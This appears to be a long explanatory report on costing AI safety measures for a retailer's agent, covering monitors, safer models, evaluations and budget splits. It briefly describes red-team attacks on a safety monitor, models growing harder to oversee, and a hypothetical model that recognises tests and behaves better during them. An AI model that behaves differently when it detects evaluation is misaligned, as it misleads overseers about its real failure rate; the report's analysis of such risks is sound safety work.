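Casoria and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each option at different levels of uncertainty, counting the costs of the model and of introducing it. Most options lost money. The more accurate rented assistants reliably paid off only when uncertainty was low and the cost of introducing them, spread over three years, was below about 10% of the existing staff cost. The most accurate self-hosted model cost about $350,000 a year for five graphics processors at $8 an hour each, but saved only about $230,000 of staff time.

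Letting the assistant work without an analyst had the largest effect on the result. With the most accurate models, a company could then justify introduction costs of 80% to 90% of the staff cost. But the main simulations assume that analysts find every error, which is less plausible if nobody checks the answers. With the best rented model and a cost of $10.22 million per breach, full automation would pay off only if missed errors led to fewer than about one breach every seven years.

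The accuracy figures come from multiple-choice tests, many of them run on outdated models, and the time per alert comes from the researchers' own experience. The finding about rework depends less on these numbers. For the retailer, an assistant with 92% accuracy would reduce the $50,400 review bill by about $8,600, not counting the cost of the assistant. It would save nothing if reviewers accepted its wrong answers.

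### Prices and delay

Casoria and colleagues collected model prices in September 2026. Their most accurate rented option cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and their medium option cost $0.15 and $0.60. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy among the rented models.

The retailer would spend about $4,600 a year to have the cheap model read all 30,000 tokens of each conversation and write a 100-token verdict. The expensive model would cost about $105,000 a year if it read every conversation and wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning on each. If it checked only the 10% that the cheap model rated most suspicious, the two together would cost about $15,000. Most of the monitor's $250,000 would then go to reviewers and the people who build and maintain the monitor.

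Monitors need maintenance because attackers adapt and models change. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's monitor with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the results to improve it, reducing the miss rate on Apollo's attacks from 12% to 7%. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee.

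Checks before an action also make the agent slower. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a monitor on about 10,000 commands. A fast classifier took 4 milliseconds per command but had a false alarm rate of 16.35%. Adding a language model to judge the flagged commands reduced that rate to 1.73% and raised the average delay to 520 milliseconds. This would add about five seconds to a conversation in which the agent takes ten actions. On one dataset in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, text classifiers took 59 to 75 milliseconds, depending on how many uncertain cases went to a slower stage.

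Falling model prices, such as Anthropic's cut for Fable 5.2, make monitoring cheaper. Halving the price of both checking models would save the retailer about $7,500 a year, while halving the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.5% would save about $25,000 in reviews. The retailer may therefore do better to spend some of the savings from lower prices on a more accurate checker.

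## What is an evaluation worth?

The comparison between the safer model and the monitor assumed that the retailer's current model fails in exactly 10% of hazards. In practice, the retailer would have to guess this rate or pay for an evaluation to estimate it. The estimate's value depends on the decisions it could change.

### Why information has value

The value of information is how much a company can expect its decision to improve if it learns something before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

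The proof, as Skyrms presents it in *The Value of Knowledge*, compares two sums:

without the test: maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

with the test: Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j)

Here k is a possible test result, j is a plan, and g(k, j) is the plan's expected payoff after that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Without the test, the company has to choose one plan to cover every result, whereas with the test it can choose the best plan for each. It could still choose the same plan every time, so the second sum can't be smaller than the first. If the same plan is best whatever the result, the two sums are equal and the test is worth nothing.

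The theorem assumes that the company interprets the result correctly and acts on it, and that testing doesn't change the thing tested. Skyrms illustrates how the second assumption can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check.

Security experts have reached a similar conclusion about penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Schneier, in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, argues that there is no point in uncovering vulnerabilities the company won't fix. He sees two good reasons to test. Either the company will fix what it finds, or its security staff need an alarming report to persuade management to spend more. An unused report can even hurt the company in a later lawsuit, where a lawyer may ask why it paid to document the weaknesses and then didn't fix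 them.

### What perfect knowledge is worth

Suppose the retailer knows that the safer model fails in 4% of hazards but has never measured its current model, whose failure rate is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. Its expected failure rate is still 10%. The table adds each plan's price to the loss that remains under it.

| Plan | If the rate is 2% | If the rate is 18% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | $200,000 | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 |
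| Safer model | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Monitor | $290,000 | $610,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | $530,000 | $530,000 | $530,000 |

Without an evaluation, the retailer should buy the monitor, at an average cost of $450,000. If it knew that the rate was 2%, it would spend nothing and lose $200,000. The "safer" model would then fail twice as often as the current one. If it knew that the rate was 18%, it would buy both protections, for a total cost of $530,000. Its average cost with perfect knowledge is therefore

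0.5 × $200,000 + 0.5 × $530,000 = $365,000

The value of perfect information is $450,000 minus $365,000, or $85,000. No test of the current model's failure rate can be worth more than this to the retailer in the first year. If the retailer would keep the same plan for several years, the information is worth more.

### What 20 tests are worth

A real test gives imperfect information, because a bad model can pass by chance. To find the test's value, the retailer works out what it would do after each possible result, then averages the costs.

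Suppose it puts its agent through 20 realistic hazards. A model with a 2% failure rate has a 0.98²⁰ = 66.8% chance of passing all of them, and a model with an 18% rate has a 0.82²⁰ = 1.9% chance. The two rates were equally likely beforehand, so after a perfect score the probability that the rate is 18% is

1.9 / (66.8 + 1.9) = 2.8%

Spending nothing would then cost the retailer $244,000 on average, and buying the monitor would cost $299,000. The same steps give the best plan for the other results.

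| Failures in 20 tests | Chance of this result | Probability that the rate is 18% | Best plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 3% | Spend nothing | $244,000 |
| 1 | 18% | 23% | Monitor | $365,000 |
| 2 or more | 48% | 94% | Both | $530,000 |

The average cost, weighted by the chance of each result, is about $402,500. The 20 tests are therefore worth about $47,500, a little over half the value of perfect information.

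| Number of tests | Value |
|---|---|
| 10 | $20,500 |
| 20 | $47,500 |
| 50 | $77,400 |
| 100 | $84,400 |

The second ten tests are worth more than the first ten. After ten tests without a failure, the retailer would still buy the monitor, because an 18% failure rate remains too likely. After 20 without a failure, it can skip the monitor and save the money. A very small evaluation may therefore not be worth buying even when a somewhat larger one is.

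### When a test is worth nothing

Now suppose the rate is either 8% or 12%. The monitor would cost the retailer $410,000 in the first case and $490,000 in the second, including the remaining loss. Buying both protections would cost $530,000 in either case, the safer model alone $600,000, and spending nothing at least $800,000. The monitor is the cheapest option at both rates, so even a perfect test of the rate would be worth nothing because it wouldn't change the retailer's choice.

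The monitor is the best plan for any failure rate between about 3.1% and 14%. Below 3.1%, the monitor costs more than it saves, and above 14%, adding the safer model is worthwhile. Before paying for a test, the retailer should therefore ask whether its failure rate could plausibly be outside that range.

An evaluation's worth depends on what the retailer believed beforehand. If it considered every rate from 0% to 20% equally likely, the average would again be 10%, but perfect information would be worth only $37,500, because the true rate would often fall where the monitor is the best choice. Twenty tests without a failure would lower the average to 4.4%, and the retailer would still buy the monitor. In the earlier example, it could safely spend nothing after the same result only because it had ruled out every rate except 2% and 18%.

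### How many tests a rare failure needs

A retailer that doesn't want to rely on its prior beliefs can use a simpler rule. A model with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly

p = 3/n

If a model has no failures in n tests, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This means a model with a higher rate would have failed at least once in 95% of such evaluations. The limit is about 3% after 100 tests without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

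The tests have to be independent. If the retailer runs 30 prompts ten times each and the model always responds the same way to a given prompt, it has 30 independent tests instead of 300, and the limit is 10% instead of 1%.

Comparing two models takes more tests than many buyers might expect. If one model fails 10% of the time and the other 4%, the retailer would need to test each on about 280 hazards to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

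This kind of testing is impractical for the rarest failures. At a million conversations a year, a 1 in 200 chance per year of exposing the whole customer database works out to one leak in 200 million conversations. The retailer would need about 600 million simulated conversations without a leak to show that the rate is no higher. It would do better to check whether the agent has permission to open more than one customer's record, which takes an engineer an afternoon.

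### What tests cost

The fees for running a model on test cases can be very small. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reports two experiments in which random re-testing of several models cost about $2.39 and $0.89. Both used public benchmarks with ready-made questions and scores, so the figures exclude the work of writing realistic cases and judging the answers.

Writing and checking the tests would probably make up most of the retailer's bill. A conversation with Fable 5.2 costs about $0.40 at the token use assumed earlier, so 100 tests would cost about $40 in fees. If an analyst earning $59.40 an hour takes an hour to write and check each test, the staff time would cost $5,940.

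At that price, going from 50 tests to 100 costs about $3,000 and adds $7,000 of value. Further tests can add at most another $600, the price of ten tests, so the retailer should stop at around 100. But if it first had to spend $90,000 on a safe copy of its ordering system, the evaluation would cost more than it could save in the first year.

### Tests that differ from real use

An evaluation measures the failure rate on test cases, which may differ from the rate in real use. A company that tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on coding, for example, would have missed its weakness when operating a computer. A retailer that tests its agent only on polite, correctly spelled requests could similarly miss failures on rude or misspelled ones.

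A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would with a customer. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 18% but recognises eight tests in nine and never fails those. It then fails 2% of all tests, the same rate as the safe model in the example, and a company cannot tell the two apart, however many tests it runs.

If the retailer takes that result at face value, it would be better off without the evaluation. The retailer will spend nothing whichever model it has, which will cost it $1,000,000 on average, whereas buying the monitor without testing would have cost it $450,000. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that the decision-maker interprets the evidence correctly.

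The retailer can make its tests more realistic by building them from past conversations. It could also check the results against live traffic, where the model has no test to recognise. But a random sample of 10,000 conversations would cost $50,000 to review, at $5 each, and would contain only about one failure.

### Why more testing doesn't correct a biased scorer

Even a realistic test can mislead if the scores are wrong. Khosravi and Huo consider a company that has to choose a model for each type of work, such as coding, answering support tickets and summarising documents, within a fixed budget. The company knows its traffic and the price of each model. It lacks what they call the quality table, which gives the average quality of each model on each type of work. If it had the table, it could solve a standard problem:

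maximise Σ w × q, subject to N × Σ w × r ≤ budget

The sums run over the types of work. For each type, w is its share of the company's requests, q is the quality of the chosen model and r is that model's price per request. N is the total number of requests.

A company could try to fill in the table from its own records, but these can be misleading. A cheap model may have good scores because the company sent it the easy requests. The scores may also not measure what the company cares about. Many companies use another language model to score answers, and it may give higher scores to long answers or to answers from a particular model.

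To correct the bias from easy requests, the company runs each model on randomly chosen requests and compares the scores with those in its records. It then averages the difference for each model and subtracts that average from the model's other recorded scores.

Averaging more scores gives a more precise estimate of a model's true quality plus the scorer's bias, so the bias remains. If a scorer gives one model five points too many on all types of work, the scores look the same as if the model really were five points better, and this can change which model the company chooses. An error that affects every model equally on a given type of work cancels out when the company compares the models.

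The same applies to the retailer's failure rate. Suppose its scorer overlooks half of all privacy leaks because an answer with the wrong customer's address still looks good. A true rate of 18% will then look like 9%, whether the retailer runs 100 tests or 100,000. The retailer will buy only the monitor and lose $80,000 a year compared with buying both protections. To find the error, it would have to check some answers against its customer records.

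Experiments with real scorers suggest that these errors can be large. Khosravi and Huo had GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, judge 19,368 pairs of chatbot answers. It agreed with the human verdict 43% of the time, and it changed its verdict 33.5% of the time when the answers swapped places. On 28.3% of the prompts in a second dataset, it chose a different answer from the one people rated most correct. A newer model might judge better, but a company would have to compare its verdicts with people's to find out.

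### Testing whether the evidence settles the choice

A company doesn't need an accurate table if every plausible version of the table leads to the same choice. Khosravi and Huo prove that a company can check this by solving the problem twice, even though there are endless possible tables.

The company first uses its estimates to find the best plan. It also decides how much the scorer's error could vary between models on the same type of work, which the paper calls the evaluator band, η. It then builds the least favourable table of scores for its plan by lowering the score of every model it chose by η/2 and raising every other score by η/2. If the plan is still the best under this table, the choice is settled.

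One unfavourable table is enough to test the original plan against every rival. Two plans differ only where they use different models, so any rival compares best with the original when, in those places, the original's scores are as low as possible and the rival's are as high as possible. The same table meets these conditions for every rival.

Suppose a retailer gets equal numbers of refund requests and order questions, and can afford a strong model for only one of them. It has to use a cheap model for the other. The strong model's quality is 0.81 on refunds, compared with 0.66 for the cheap model, and 0.90 on order questions, compared with 0.86. The strong model improves quality more on refunds, so the retailer plans to use it there.

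| Average quality | At the estimates | Least favourable table, η = 0.02 | Least favourable table, η = 0.128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model on refunds | 0.835 | 0.825 | 0.771 |
| Strong model on order questions | 0.780 | 0.790 | 0.844 |

With a band of 0.02, the plan is still the better choice even under the least favourable table, so the retailer can stop testing. The choice is unsettled if the band is 0.128, because the other plan then does better under the least favourable table.

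A company that wants the cheapest model whose quality is within some tolerance of the best can use a similar check. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the band is 0.02, a model that scores within 0.03 of the best other model certainly qualifies, and one that scores more than 0.07 below it certainly does not. The choice is settled if no model between those two limits costs less than the cheapest model that certainly qualifies.

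### Buying evidence only where it could change the choice

When the check fails, more evidence could matter for the types of work on which the two plans differ. Khosravi and Huo's method, CASE, uses these differences to choose what to test next. It swaps in each alternative model on each type of work, rearranges the rest of the plan to stay within budget, and looks for the swap that loses the least quality. It then buys random tests of that alternative, or of the model it would replace, and repeats the check. It stops when the choice is settled or the testing budget runs out.

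These tests improve the estimates but don't narrow the band, because they use the same scorer. They can still decide which plan to choose if they increase the plan's lead over the other plans.

CASE worked well against the bias from easy requests. In experiments on LLMRouterBench, a public set of models' scores on many prompts, choosing models based on biased records gave quality 0.0499 below that of the best possible plan. CASE reduced this loss by 32%, to 0.0338, while testing at most 35% of the combinations of model and work. Unlimited testing with the same type of correction would have reduced it only to 0.0318.

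A company may be able to get this benefit without paying for tests. If its software chooses a model for each request partly at random and records the probability of each choice, statistical methods alone can correct the records. In the same experiments, these methods did about as well as CASE. None of the datasets in the paper contained such probabilities, so the researchers had to take them from their own simulated router.

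CASE was much less successful at settling choices. To measure a realistic band, Khosravi and Huo used records from a video service, treating clicks as the score and likes as the outcome the company wanted. The median band was 0.128. They then checked 210 cases on LLMRouterBench, using 30 random divisions of the data at each of seven budgets. At a band of 0.128, the evidence settled only one case.

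That result applies more to video clicks than to a careful evaluation of a language model. A band of 0.02 would settle 65 of the 210 cases. But the band for GPT-4o-mini's judgements of chatbot answers was 0.336, wider than the one for clicks, so a company can't assume that an automatic scorer will do better.

Choices were easier to settle when the budget was tight. When the company could spend 1.25 times the minimum, half the plans tolerated a band of at least 0.0456. At eight times the minimum, that figure fell to 0.0026, because the company could afford many more rival plans.

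In the video records, correcting only one of the two biases led to a worse choice. Choosing from the uncorrected records lost 1.76 likes per thousand views, and CASE lost 1.57, a difference within the margin of error. Perfectly correcting the bias from selective assignment lost 2.01, because the other bias had been partly cancelling it out.

Better information was valuable, though it rarely settled the choice. The next table shows the results on LLMRouterBench when the company could spend up to $4,557 per million requests.

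| Information used | Quality achieved | Spending per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Company's records | 0.480 | $3,109 |
| Records corrected with random tests | 0.492 | $3,850 |
| True outcomes | 0.526 | $4,386 |

The company left much of its budget unspent because its records made cheap models look better than they were. Random tests recovered about a quarter of the lost quality. Recovering the rest would have required a better scorer.

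In another experiment, on 150 paid software tasks, the total cost with the best single model was $71,625. Choosing models by their measured success rates reduced it to $70,625, and knowing in advance which model would succeed on each task would have reduced it to $35,625. The $35,000 difference is an upper limit on what better information could save, because no evaluation could predict the result of every task.

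CASE also relies on the band the company supplies, so it may treat a bad choice as settled if the company underestimates its scorer's bias. It does not account for random sampling error, which matters when the company runs few tests.

### Testing to find weaknesses and fix them

Besides testing to choose between products, the retailer can test to find and repair particular weaknesses. *Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) models a company with up to 25 weak points, each costing one unit per round to protect. It extends the model in Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link*, in which attackers strike the cheapest unprotected point each round.

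The company has only a rough idea of which points are easiest to attack. It protects some at the start and then goes through the same steps each round:

1. It can pay for a penetration test, which may reveal the weakest unprotected point.
2. If the test succeeds, the company protects that point.
3. If any remaining point is worth attacking, an attacker strikes the weakest one and the company takes a loss.
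4. The company can then protect the point that the attacker used.

An attack therefore gives the company the same information as a successful test but costs much more. In the paper's main example, an attack costs 25 units and a test costs half a unit.

Suppose ten points still need protection and every test succeeds. Without tests, the company suffers ten attacks, which cost 250 units. With a test each round, it finds two weak points per round, one from the test and one from the attack, so it suffers five attacks. It saves 125 units of losses, but pays 2.5 units for five tests and 30 units more for protection because it installs the protection earlier, which leaves a net gain of 92.5 units.

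Böhme and Félegyházi prove that once testing is worth starting, the company should continue until no point is worth attacking. In their model, every successful test leads to another repair and prevents one attack. Later tests have a larger net benefit because they bring forward less spending on protection. The retailer in the earlier example, by contrast, should stop after about 100 tests because more results would hardly change its choice of plan.

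A company that can test also installs fewer protections at the start and spends the money on finding out which ones it needs. In most settings, testing increases the losses prevented per dollar of security spending, by up to 50 percentage points. If a test costs ten times as much as protecting one point for a round, the return per dollar can fall, even though the company's total profit still rises.

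The rule to keep testing assumes that every repair works completely and that the list of weak points never changes. These assumptions suit ordinary software better than AI. Neither is safe when a filter may block only one wording of a prompt injection and the provider can change the model between tests.

### Testing before launch

Repairs usually cost less before a system goes into use. Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson (2016), in *The Days Before Zero Day*, add pre-launch design reviews and software tests to the same weakest-link model. They cite a NASA survey in which fixing an error in operation cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as fixing it at the requirements stage. In their own model, the cost rises tenfold from each phase to the next.

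Reviews and tests have two benefits in this model. They reduce the company's uncertainty about which points are weakest, and they make the system harder to attack, because the company fixes everything it finds. The difference in attack cost between one weak point and the next is

Δx = √(1 + 0.6 × reviews + 0.3 × tests)

where 0.6 and 0.3 are the assumed effectiveness of a review and a test. Without either, Δx is 1. With eight reviews and 24 tests it is about 3.6, so far fewer points are cheap enough to be worth attacking.

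The table gives the model's score for return on security investment when the company installs the best number of protections at launch.

| Work before launch | Return score | Protections at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None, with high uncertainty about weak points | 25.1 | 0 |
| None, with perfect knowledge of weak points | 33.5 | 11 |
| 1 review and 1 test | 34.5 | 5 |
| 8 reviews and 24 tests | 44.6 | 3 |
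| 25 reviews and 25 tests | 42.6 | 3 |

Perfect knowledge alone raises the score by 8.4 points. Eight reviews and 24 tests raise it by 19.5, so at least 11.1 of those must come from the repairs. Doing 25 of each lowers the return, because the extra work costs more than it saves.

Heitzenrater and colleagues describe the scenario as hypothetical, and the exact numbers depend on the effectiveness and costs they chose. A deployer also has fewer ways to fix the problems it finds, but the changes it can make to the agent are cheapest before staff and customers rely on it.

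## How should a fixed budget be split between the three?

A safer model and a monitor both reduce the same expected loss, so the retailer can compare them dollar for dollar. An evaluation reduces that loss only if it changes a decision. The simplest approach is to split the money between the model and the monitor first, then work out when to spend some of it on evaluation.

### The equal-proportion rule

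Suppose the retailer could buy any amount of either protection. If m stands for 1 − c, the share of failures that the monitor misses, the expected loss is

h × H × p × m

One more dollar for the model removes h × H × m × |p′|, where |p′| is the drop in the failure rate that the dollar buys. One more dollar for the monitor removes h × H × p × |m′|. While one amount is larger, the retailer can reduce its loss by moving money to that protection. It should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by h × H × p × m gives

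|p′|/p = |m′|/m

The last dollar spent on each protection should cut the expected loss by the same proportion. The number of hazards and the harm per failure affect how much to spend in total, but not how to split it. A protection also shouldn't get more money just because it fails more often. Cutting the share of failures a monitor misses from 30% to 27% reduces the expected loss exactly as much as cutting the share of hazards in which the model fails from 7% to 6.3%, because both are 10% reductions.

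Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive an equivalent condition but conclude that money should shift from the model to oversight when failures are likely to get through. That doesn't follow from their equation, in which a monitor that lets more failures through raises the return on a better model. Their example also counts against this conclusion. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. With the figures they assume, stronger oversight would have cut the expected loss to $74 million, and better testing would have cut it to $45 million.

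To apply the rule, the retailer can use the Gordon–Loeb curves that it earlier fitted to its two offers:

p = 10%/(1 + x/133,333) and m = 1/(1 + y/62,500)

where x is spending on the model and y is spending on the monitor. The next dollar removes a fraction 1/(133,333 + x) of the loss if it goes to the model, and 1/(62,500 + y) if it goes to the monitor. These are equal when y is about $71,000 more than x. The first $71,000 should therefore go to the monitor, and the retailer should split everything after that equally.

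| Split of $200,000 | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|
| All on the model | $400,000 |
| All on the monitor | $238,000 |
| Half on each | $220,000 |
| $65,000 on the model, $135,000 on the monitor | $213,000 |

If the current model failed in 20% of hazards instead of 10%, every loss in the table would double and the best split would stay the same. The equal split is only $7,000 worse than the best one, so a rough estimate of the curves is good enough here.

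### The four totals

The retailer's real offers are all-or-nothing, so it has four plans to compare.

| Plan | Spending | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Safer model only | $200,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Monitor only | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Both | $450,000 | $80,000 | $530,000 |

Buying the monitor alone is cheapest. On its own, the safer model removes $600,000 of loss and the monitor removes $800,000, but together they remove only $920,000 because they prevent many of the same failures. They are only partial substitutes, since each removes some loss that the other leaves.

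With the monitor in place, the safer model cuts the failures that get through from 20 a year to 8. Preventing those 12 failures costs $200,000, so adding the model pays only if a failure costs more than about $16,700. At $20,000 per failure, the total cost, including failures, is $610,000 with both protections and $650,000 with the monitor alone. If a failure costs less than $3,125, the retailer should buy neither. At these prices, buying only the safer model is never the best plan.

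### When the same cases defeat both

These totals assume that the monitor catches 80% of failures whichever model it is used on. Suppose instead that it catches all 60 of the current model's easy-to-spot failures and half of the 40 hard ones, which is still 80% overall. If the safer model eliminates exactly the 60 easy failures, the monitor catches only half of the remaining 40, and the total for both rises to $650,000.

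Software engineers faced the problem of overlapping failures long before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, describe systems that run two separately written programs in case one fails. If each program fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that the failures are rarely, if ever, independent, because both programs receive the same inputs and some inputs are harder than others. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise attributes much of the overlap in AI safeguards' failures to the difficulty of the case.

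Failures can also overlap less than chance would predict. Littlewood and Strigini advise designers to make each layer strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. The table shows how much the overlap matters to the retailer.

| Share of the safer model's failures that the monitor catches | Failures that get through | Total for both | Harm per failure at which adding the model pays |
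|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | $450,000 | Above $10,000 |
| 80% | 8 | $530,000 | Above $16,700 |
| 50% | 20 | $650,000 | Never |

If each failure costs $10,000, the safer model breaks even at best, because the monitor leaves only $200,000 of loss to remove.

Buying more monitors of the same kind reduces error only up to a limit, because monitors built on the same model are likely to have correlated errors. If a company averages the scores of N monitors whose errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the combined error is that of a single monitor multiplied by [(1 − r)/N + r], according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). With r = 0.5, four monitors still have 62.5% of the variance of one, and adding more can't bring it below 50%.

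### When protections strengthen each other

Two protections are complements if each is worth more when the company has the other. This can happen when neither alone makes a use of AI safe enough to launch. Suppose letting the agent issue refunds would save the retailer $800,000 a year in staff time, with the same hazards and prices as before but $30,000 of harm per failure. The total cost would be $1,400,000 with only the safer model and $850,000 with only the monitor. Either cost exceeds the savings, so the retailer would not launch with just one protection, and buying just one would be worth nothing. With both, the total cost would be $690,000 and the retailer would gain $110,000.

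*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) finds the same pattern in computer networks that use a firewall, which blocks suspicious outsiders, and an intrusion detection system, which raises an alarm about suspicious activity inside the network. With the best settings, the two are complements only if the company would otherwise keep outsiders out altogether, and substitutes if it would let them in anyway.

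The best firewall setting also depends on whether there is a detection system behind it. In one of their examples, a firewall on its own should be set to stop 55% of illegitimate outsiders, which also turns away 13% of legitimate ones. With a detection system behind it, the best setting stops 49% and turns away 10%. A retailer with a good monitor could similarly choose a model that refuses fewer honest customers. However, part of the detection system's value comes from deterring people who fear punishment, and the retailer's agent can't be deterred that way.

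If the two technologies are poorly configured, they can conflict, and a company that uses both can do worse than a company that uses just one. Adding a second layer without adjusting the first is therefore risky.

### Purchases in large units

When purchases come only in large units, the retailer should compare the expected loss under each combination it can afford. Buying whatever gives the best value per dollar until the money runs out can leave a higher expected loss. Suppose the retailer has $450,000 and a third offer, a $60,000 filter that stops 40% of failures independently of the other protections. The filter and the monitor give the best value per dollar. Together they cost $310,000 and leave an expected loss of $120,000, but the remaining $140,000 isn't enough to buy the safer model. Buying the model and the monitor instead would use the whole budget and reduce the expected loss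 to $80,000.

The better plan depends on what happens to unspent money. If the retailer can keep it, the filter and monitor are the better choice, with a total of $430,000 against $530,000. If the department loses whatever it doesn't spend, its manager has a reason to buy the more expensive pair.

A budget can also fall just short of a good purchase. Without the filter, $240,000 buys only the safer model and leaves an expected loss of $400,000. Another $10,000 would buy the monitor and halve that loss, so the retailer should ask for a larger budget before settling for the model.

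Indirect costs, such as delays and extra work for staff, belong in the comparison too. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) finds that they can change which combination of security controls is best. A company that expects a much better monitor next year may also do well to wait, since *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* shows that an expected change in technology can lower the best amount to invest.

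### When to pay for an evaluation

The retailer should run an evaluation first when the result could change a purchase that is expensive to reverse. Otherwise, it can buy the monitor straight away and later use the monitor's records to write realistic tests.

The retailer may learn more by testing how its protections work together than by testing either alone. Suppose each failure costs $40,000, and the monitor is equally likely to catch 80% or 50% of the safer model's failures. Including failures, the monitor alone would cost $1,050,000. Using both would cost $770,000 if the catch rate is 80% and $1,250,000 if it is 50%, an average of $1,010,000, so without a test the retailer would buy both. If it knew the catch rate, it could skip the safer model when the rate is 50%, which would lower the average cost to $910,000 and make perfect information worth $100,000.

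Testing the monitor on 20 of the safer model's failures would be worth about $82,000. The model fails in 4% of hazards, so producing 20 failures would take about 500 test cases, which would cost $30,000 at the earlier price of roughly $60 each. If each failure cost the company $10,000, the same test would be worth nothing, because the monitor alone would be cheaper at either catch rate.

The retailer should test again whenever something could have changed the failure rate or the catch rate, such as a new model version, a new tool or a new kind of attack. Repeat tests are cheaper because the cases already exist. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each answer, rerunning 280 cases costs about $2,900. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 10%. Without a monitor, that rise would cost the retailer $50,000 a month. If the problem would otherwise last a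 month, the rerun saves money on average if the chance of such a rise is above about 7%.

Repeating old test cases yields less information each time. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* shows that repeated runs of one test method are not independent, and that treating them as independent always makes the software look more reliable than it is. Some of the money for repeat tests should therefore go to new cases and different methods.

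### How costs grow with traffic

Fees for a safer model grow with the number of conversations, as do the costs of running a monitor and reviewing its flags. Building the monitor costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose $185,000 of the monitor's cost is fixed and the other $65,000 grows with traffic. The table shows spending plus remaining loss.

| Conversations a year | Neither | Safer model | Monitor | Both |
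|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $211,500 | $219,500 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $600,000 | $450,000 | $530,000 |
| 10,000,000 | $10,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $2,835,000 | $3,635,000 |

Below about 550,000 conversations a year, the safer model is the better purchase. A small retailer could still do better with a ready-made monitor priced by use.

Evaluation benefits large companies even more, because most of its cost is fixed. In the earlier example, where the current model failed in either 2% or 18% of hazards, 100 tests were worth $84,400 to a retailer with a million conversations. If the stakes grow with traffic, the same tests are worth about $8,400 at 100,000 conversations and $844,000 at ten million. They cost $6,000 at any size, or $96,000 if the retailer first has to build a safe copy of its ordering system. If it has to build the copy, testing pays for itself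 in the first year only above about 1.1 million conversations.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows that the same logic applies to safety training. Training is a one-off cost, while accidents increase with the amount of text the model processes, so a larger market justifies more training. If doubling the training data halves the accident rate, a market four times as large justifies twice the investment, or half as much per customer. In Choi's model, by contrast, the best level of security spending grows in direct proportion to deployment, because wider use gives attackers more targets.

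### An attacker who moves second

The calculations so far treat the number of hazards as fixed, but attackers may give up if an attack no longer pays. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study how to divide money between discovering weaknesses and repairing them after an attack. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a move and the other responds after seeing it. Here the game has three steps:

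1. The defender pays for discovery, through automated tests or human testers, and for faster repair.
2. The attacker sees these investments and decides how much effort to put into finding a weakness.
3. Both sides search. If the defender finds the weakness first, no harm follows. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker exploits it until the defender repairs it.

Faster discovery makes the attacker less likely to win the race, and faster repair makes winning less valuable. The attacker gives up when

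discovery rate × repair rate ≥ T

The threshold, T, is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by how productive its search is and divided by the cost of its effort. When the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate is below T, the chance of a successful attack is 1 − √(discovery rate × repair rate/T).

Suppose both rates start at 1 and T is 4, so half of all attacks succeed. The defender can stop the attacks by raising either rate to 4 or both rates to 2. If a unit of each costs the same, raising both is cheaper because it takes two units instead of three. In general, deterrence is cheapest when raising either rate by a further 1% costs the same, unless one rate is already higher than that balance requires. The equal-proportion rule applies here, as before, because the two rates multiply.

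Deterrence may still cost more than it saves. With the same starting rates and a loss of 8 per unit of time under attack, the best plan depends on the prices of discovery and repair.

| Price of a unit of discovery | Price of a unit of repair | Best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 6 or more | Buy nothing more |
| 1 or less | Any | Deter the attacker |
| Any | 0.25 or less | Deter the attacker |
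| Any other combination | Any other combination | Improve one or both, and accept some attacks |

At prices of 1.5 and 2, for example, the defender should buy some of each. A third of attacks then succeed instead of half, and the average time under attack falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

When attacks are very cheap to mount, the defender should spend its money on repair. At the lowest attack cost that Majumdar and Chavan tried, the best plan was to buy no extra discovery and more than double the repair rate. The defender's total cost was then 4.10, compared with 6.57 if it could pay only for discovery. As attacks become more expensive, discovery becomes worth buying, followed by deterrence. Once attacks are expensive enough, the existing defences deter the attacker and the defender doesn't need to buy anything.

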